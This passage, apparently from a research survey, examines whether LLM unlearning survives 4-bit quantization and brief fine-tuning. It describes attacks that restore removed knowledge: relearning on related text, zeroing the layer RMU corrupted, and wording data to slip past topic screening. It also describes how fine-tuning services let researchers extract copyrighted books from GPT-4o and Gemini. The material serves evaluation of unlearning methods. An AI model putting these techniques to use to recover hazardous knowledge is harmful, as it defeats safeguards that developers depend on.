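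In a later experiment on MUSE, reported in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026) did not reproduce the large recovery. They ran the same six methods on Llama-2-7B. Several had barely worked. GA with training on the retain set, for example, left a verbatim score of 52.2 on the news articles, against the original's 56.9. But GA with the KL constraint had lowered the verbatim score on the books to 0 while keeping the model useful, and the score stayed at 0 at 4 bits. The largest signs of recovery appear only when scores are compared with those of the quantized original. With NPO and the KL constraint, knowledge of the news articles went from 72 to 85 percent of the original's. The paper presents its results as consistent with the rounding explanation, but its baselines are better evidence that recovery depends on the training run.

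Results on TOFU also vary with the measure. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about 400 unlearned versions of a Llama model with 1 billion weights, excluding those that had lost more than 20 percent of their usefulness or had not appeared to forget. Its stability score is the value of a measure before 4-bit quantization divided by its value afterward, capped at 1. The score was 0.93 for ROUGE, so the models' answers had not moved much closer to the correct ones. But it was 0.60 for the probability of the correct answer and between 0.48 and 0.61 for tests of whether a text was in the training data. Quantization can evidently make forgotten content more likely without making it the model's first answer.

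In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) found greater stability in 150 unlearned TOFU models, with scores of 0.93 for ROUGE and 0.92 for probability. Their formula penalizes increases less than the older one (a value that doubles scores 0.67 instead of 0.50), but it also penalizes decreases. They added this penalty because quantization can lower ROUGE by degrading the model's writing, and the older formula rewards that drop. Some of their NPO models also used learning rates two to five times higher than those of Zhang and colleagues' models. A higher learning rate makes each training update larger, and larger updates would survive rounding more often, so this may explain part of the difference.

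### Remedies and their costs

An obvious remedy for the rounding problem is to change the weights more. Zhang and colleagues' version, SURE, uses training steps about ten times larger but updates only the parts of the network that most influence the forget loss. Without this restriction, when the larger steps were applied to the whole network, GA with the KL constraint scored 1.6 on the retained material about the books, compared with 46.5 under SURE.

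For that method, SURE lowered the verbatim score at 4 bits from 75.6 to 16.4, near the retrained model's 13.6. It also lowered the quantized model's score on retain-set questions from 51.3 to 35.5. The damage was worse with GA and training on the retain set, where even at full precision truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 and factuality from 6.7 to 0.0. The truthfulness test is multiple-choice, so guessing would score far above 0.2 percent. The same model's general knowledge score rose from 22.8 to 29.2, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the damage.

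Abitante and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains two much smaller matrices whose product is added to them. This limits the kinds of change that training can make and permits larger steps. They merge this product into the weights before quantizing. In their best case, GA with the KL constraint on the books, both memorization scores stayed near 0 at 4 bits, and the retain-set score was 50.3, compared with 44.1 without LoRA. But Zhang and colleagues' quantized retrained model had a knowledge score of 24.1, so a score of 0 suggests that unlearning had gone too far. On the news articles, the LoRA version of this method had barely forgotten anything, with a verbatim score of 52.3 at full precision. Because the versions without LoRA showed no large recovery either, the experiment cannot show that LoRA prevented one.

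QUAIL adds a penalty when the model's raw scores for possible next tokens are too close to the original's on the forget set. For each token the penalty is

max(0, m − |z′ − z|),

where z and z′ are the scores before and after unlearning and m is the required margin, which Mishra and Mehreen set at 0.5. The abstract says that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but the results don't support that. Without the penalty, the verbatim score on the news articles was 24.4 at 4 bits. With it, the scores ranged from 24.2 to 37.0 depending on the settings, and the quantized original scored 36.2. The theory has a gap too. Millions of tiny weight changes can add up to a large difference in output, so a margin on the outputs does not force any single weight across a rounding boundary.

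Wang and colleagues simulate rounding on the most sensitive weights during training and update only selected layers. For GA with the KL constraint on the news articles, their 4-bit model had a verbatim score of 22.2 and a retain-set score of 38.9, compared with 19.3 and 32.5 for SURE, so it leaked slightly more text but remained more useful. Its verbatim score was higher under AWQ, at 26.0, so success with one quantizer does not guarantee the same result with another.

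Other recent methods also hold up fairly well. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that the verbatim score at 4 bits rises by 4.7 to 5.8 on news and is practically unchanged at 0.9 on the books. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery on MUSE or WMDP at either precision, but some loss of usefulness at 4 bits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) measures the share of edited weights that cross a rounding boundary and finds that edits concentrated in selected layers survive better than edits spread across the model.

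### What survival at 4 bits means

An unlearned model passes this test if its update is large enough to survive rounding, whether the update removes the content or only suppresses it more strongly. For example, with SURE, NPO and training on the retain set, the 4-bit model's verbatim score on the news articles was 21.1, close to the retrained model's 18.5. But it scored −99.6 on MUSE's measure of statistical traces, almost the same as the original model's −99.8, while a retrained model scores 0 at full precision. Its training on the articles could therefore still be detected.

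Passing the test also shows only that unlearning survives the compression the tester tried. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, can serve as a similar test because it also adds no information. Its effect depends on whether the weights that unlearning changed are small, while the effect of quantization depends on how far each weight is from a rounding boundary, so a model can pass one test and fail the other.

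Both kinds of compression also change the model without searching for the forgotten content. In Lee, Kim and Jo's 150 models, the stability of ROUGE was 0.93 under quantization but 0.20 under one pass of relearning. A score of 1 would mean that the unlearned model improved only as much as a retrained one. The next section describes a model whose content returned under fine-tuning but not under quantization.

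## Testing with further fine-tuning

Relearning means briefly fine-tuning an unlearned model. It can undo changes that survive quantization, because it moves the weights in whatever direction lowers the training loss. But it also adds information, which probably explains part of the rise in score when Lynch and colleagues fine-tuned the "Who's Harry Potter" model on excerpts from the novels.

### Related text without the answers

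Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tried to avoid this problem by fine-tuning on text related to the forgotten content but without the answers. In one test they trained Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels, questions about them and fan discussions, then used Eldan and Russinovich's method to make the model unlearn this material. Next they fine-tuned it on one of the novels, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". They then asked it ten questions whose answer is Hermione Granger, such as which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The unlearned model's answer to that question was "Emily", but after 400 steps of fine-tuning it gave the right name.

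Relearning recovered the name in more than 70 percent of cases after light unlearning. Deeper unlearning made the name harder to recover. Longer relearning didn't always help, and after 1,600 steps the answer to the house-elf question was another character, Dolores Umbridge.

The training text never mentions the name, so the name must already have been in the model's weights. But all ten questions have the same answer, so a model that output "Hermione" whenever someone asked about a clever student at Hogwarts would pass. The result is good evidence that her name survived, but weaker evidence that information about what she did survived too.

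In a similar test on TOFU, researchers fine-tuned models on material that named only one book by each invented author, then asked for the titles of the authors' books. An unlearned version of Phi-1.5, a small language model, produced titles missing from that material in 40 percent of cases after 30 steps and in 20 percent after 60. A Phi-1.5 model that had never been trained on the authors produced none after the same fine-tuning.

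Fine-tuning can also restore longer passages. Hu and colleagues made a Llama-2 chat model memorize eight paragraphs of a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn them. They then fine-tuned it on a few pages of general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione. Given the first half of 80-word passages, the model could again complete some of them word for word. The facts alone don't explain this, because training an ordinary Llama-2 model on them left its ROUGE-L score on the passages at about 0.14.

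For WMDP, the training text was general background on the subjects of 15 questions, with the answers filtered out. The test was 70 questions without their answer options, and GPT-4 rated each written answer from 1 to 10. After this training, the average rating for a model unlearned with gradient ascent rose from 1.27 to 6.2, close to the original model's level. However, the unlearned model had mostly produced broken text, so part of the increase could be because it could write sentences again.

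On multiple-choice questions, the gradient-ascent model scored 24.7 percent before relearning, 25.1 percent after training on gibberish, and 47.8 percent after training on relevant background in English. Fine-tuning on just any text was therefore not enough to raise the score much. But Hu and colleagues did not report how much the same background text would help a model that lacked the knowledge, so it is unclear how much of the gain was recovery.

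### Why part of a text can bring back the rest

Hu and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of each token, as GA and NPO do, leaves the associations between parts of a text intact, so restoring one part can restore another. To test this, they trained Llama-2-7B to memorize lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair, and fine-tuned it on lists cut off right after "Anthony". The table gives the share of 100 test prompts for which the model produced the pair again.

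| Relearning steps | Pair appeared once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Training on "Anthony" also made "Mark" more likely, provided the model had seen the two together often enough. If the same is true of real text, a famous passage that appears on thousands of web pages should be easier to bring back than a fact that appears once.

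Relearning was less effective against RMU. It raised an RMU model's multiple-choice accuracy from 30.9 to 48.1 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for the original model. But the rating of its written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, compared with 5.92 for the original, and most of those answers repeated a single token. Hu and colleagues then set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before fine-tuning. The rating then rose to 4.84, but multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3 percent. This attack requires knowing which layer RMU corrupted, so an RMU model's resistance depends partly on what the attacker knows about the method.

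### Whether fine-tuning teaches the content anew

A model may still learn something useful from training text that leaves out the answers. Feng and colleagues wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each TOFU author and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which predates TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, even though the model had never seen the authors and facts about one invented person should reveal nothing about another. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. Hu and colleagues' control model may have been unaffected because it had to produce exact titles, which are much harder to guess than one option in four.

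Deeb and Roger designed a test that deals with the objection more directly. They collect facts that are nearly independent of one another, unlearn all of them, fine-tune the model on four-fifths and test it on the rest. They also give the original model the same training, and calculate

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after training / accuracy of the original model after training.

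Anything the original model gains from the question format or from shared patterns raises the denominator too. The test is meant to estimate, from the outside, the mutual information that the paper uses to define removal.

Deeb and Roger applied this test mainly to Llama-3-8B, with 628 facts for training and 157 for testing. Their datasets included the years of twentieth-century events, groups of MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP with fewer overlapping questions. They compared gradient ascent with a retain loss, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent with every method when unlearning had reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 percent.

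The formula doesn't correct for guessing, so it somewhat overstates recovery. If the original model scored 60 percent, for example, a recovery rate of 88 percent would mean the unlearned model scored about 53 percent. Guessing alone would be expected to score 25 percent, and subtracting that from both scores would lower the recovery rate to about 79 percent, which is still most of the knowledge.

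Fine-tuning restored high accuracy on the unlearned historical years even when Deeb and Roger had applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25 percent. Very little training may be needed. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set raised an RMU model's accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 29.9 to 61.6 percent.

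Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can detect knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that had learned the birthdays did not change. Accuracy on these birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and training on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 percent.

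Results were different when fine-tuning had added the facts in the normal way and unlearning could then change all the layers. For random birthdays, the recovery rate stayed high with RMU but was below 35 percent with the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 percent accuracy after the same training, so if the original model scored close to 100 percent, a recovery rate below 35 percent means that the training recovered almost none of the unlearned information. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which later training can easily reverse.

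This matters for TOFU and MUSE because both add the content to be unlearned by fine-tuning. A method that withstands relearning on these benchmarks may still fail on what a model learned in pretraining, which is what most developers want to remove. However, Deeb and Roger tried only one dataset added by fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues did recover some TOFU titles.

### Sentence structure and topic

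Feng and colleagues found that relearning generally took fewer examples when the training text had the same format as the unlearning data. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues argue that similar sentence structure does more than a shared topic to bring back forgotten content.

Yoon and colleagues began with BLUR, a 2025 benchmark that had ranked training texts by topic and found that the topics closest to the unlearned material led to the most recovery. The sets of texts differed in size, so a single pass through each gave some models more training updates than others. Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of updates and recorded the highest score reached during training. Most of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, meaningless Latin filler text worked about as well as passages about Harry Potter.

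Their main experiment used TOFU. They unlearned ten authors and then asked for each author's full name, given details such as place and date of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same ten authors. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the set about the same authors recovered nothing, while training on the similarly worded set brought the forgotten names back within a few updates.

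The result is more striking because the set about the same authors contained the names needed to answer the test questions. It included an answer saying that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, yet training on the set did not help the model name the author born there.

Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the standard phrases in the answers. Unlearning had suppressed these phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", more strongly than the names that follow them. Training on other authors restored the phrases, which also brought back the names. This fits Hu and colleagues' experiment with paired names, where restoring the first part of a sequence also restored the next.

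The evidence from BLUR is less convincing. Yoon and colleagues measure similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. The Latin filler scored 0.18 for similarity to the Harry Potter questions, and the related passages scored 0.19. Filler text has no English sentence structure, so the scores may reflect little more than chance overlap between letters. Filler also doesn't always work, since gibberish did not improve WMDP accuracy in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

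If sentence structure matters this much, a company that screens customers' fine-tuning data for forbidden topics could miss the data most likely to undo its unlearning. Yoon and colleagues suggest paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the method has to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on paraphrased questions, relearning recovered no names. The model also kept more of its other knowledge, with a ROUGE score of 0.41 on the retain set, compared with 0.10 without paraphrasing. But the relearning questions kept their original wording, and an attacker who varied it might recover some names.

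### Memorized books in commercial models

Fine-tuning can also release text from large commercial models. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages, then tested them on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. The test prompts described what happens in a passage but did not quote it at length. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers needed only the fine-tuning services the companies offer to customers.

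This tests refusal training and output filters, not unlearning. It is relevant to claims that information has been removed from a model because it shows how much text a model can store without normally producing it.

Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers per passage and measured the share of a book's words that appeared in any answer as part of a matching run of at least five words, excluding matches already in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged about 7 percent, and its longest match was 26 words. After training only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the three models averaged 49 percent on books by other authors, and some matches exceeded 460 words.

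The average can give an exaggerated impression, because most of the matched words were in short runs. Runs of five to nine words accounted for 77 percent of the matched words when the models had trained on a different author, and 90 percent when they had trained on the same author. Many such runs are ordinary phrases, but the reported scores were well above the level expected by chance, which was estimated from comparisons with unrelated books. Runs of 50 words or more made up 5.6 percent of the matched words in the Murakami experiment, or roughly 3 percent of an average book. The share was far higher for a few books. GPT-4o reproduced 69 percent of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

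To check whether the fine-tuning task itself was responsible, Liu and colleagues trained the models on computer-generated stories instead. The models then produced only slightly more matching text than before and almost no long matching passages. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels had about the same effect as training on Murakami's. Liu and colleagues conclude that training on text from the original training data reactivates other memorized text. However, they ran this comparison on only one book, *The Handmaid's Tale*, and the synthetic stories differ from novels in style as well as origin.

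Llama-3.1-405B allows a more direct comparison, because its developer released the weights from before and after instruction training. Coverage was 92 percent in the base model, fell to between 10.5 and 24.5 percent after instruction training, and rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 percent after fine-tuning on Murakami. Instruction training had evidently suppressed the text without removing it.

### Models that resist relearning

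Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, sent Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, 100 successive requests to unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent at a moderate learning rate cut accuracy on the forget set from 78.9 to 9.1 percent and on the retain set from 65.5 to 6.2 percent. Jailbreaks, quantization and worked examples in the prompt could not restore models that had collapsed in this way, but brief fine-tuning raised accuracy to 80.0 percent on the forget set and 65.0 percent on the retain set.

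This experiment retrained the model on the forget set itself, so the first score may include new learning. The second score is better evidence, because training on the forget set would hardly teach the model the retain set from scratch. Most of what the model had known must therefore still have been in the weights.

At a learning rate six times higher, the same procedure reduced both scores to zero, and relearning raised them only to about 2 percent. This model resisted relearning because it no longer worked. A test for traces of the training data would not have revealed this, since the model's score on it rose to 74.5 after relearning, above the original model's 70.8. Testers therefore have to check that a resistant model can still learn.

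Xu and colleagues also report one case of what they call seemingly irreversible forgetting without collapse, using WAGLE, a method that restricts unlearning to the most influential weights. After 50 unlearning requests, accuracy on the forget set was 27.8 percent, and training on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5 percent. But accuracy on the retain set had also dropped, from 65.5 to 51.4 percent, and the relearning text was deliberately weak. In their main experiments, training on as little as a tenth of the forget set restored performance.

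Anyone who can run only some of these tests therefore needs to know how well they agree. Fan and colleagues compared twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using WMDP's biosecurity material. Methods that withstood optimized jailbreak prompts also tended to withstand relearning on the forget set. Resistance to these prompts was less closely linked to resistance to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic and judging the tone of film reviews. NPO did better than RMU under relearning on the forget set but worse under fine-tuning on unrelated tasks.

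Damaged models may explain part of this agreement. Fan and colleagues suggest that NPO and similar methods resist jailbreaks because they impair a model's ability to write, and the NPO model's answers to open questions were often malformed. Quantization results did little to predict the effects of fine-tuning. At 4 bits, the NPO and RMU models scored 28 and 26 percent on WMDP, about the same as at full precision, but fine-tuning weakened unlearning in the same study.

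Some methods train a model to resist relearning during later fine-tuning. NPO+SAM optimizes for weights at which small changes do not undo the unlearning, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. Both improved resistance in Fan and colleagues' tests, but TAR reduced performance on open-ended tasks much more than RMU did.

Whether a model seems to resist fine-tuning can also depend on how many settings the tester tries. Deeb and Roger examined RepNoise, a method that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning harder. They tried a wide range of learning rates and training lengths, and eventually got the RepNoise model to an accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model.
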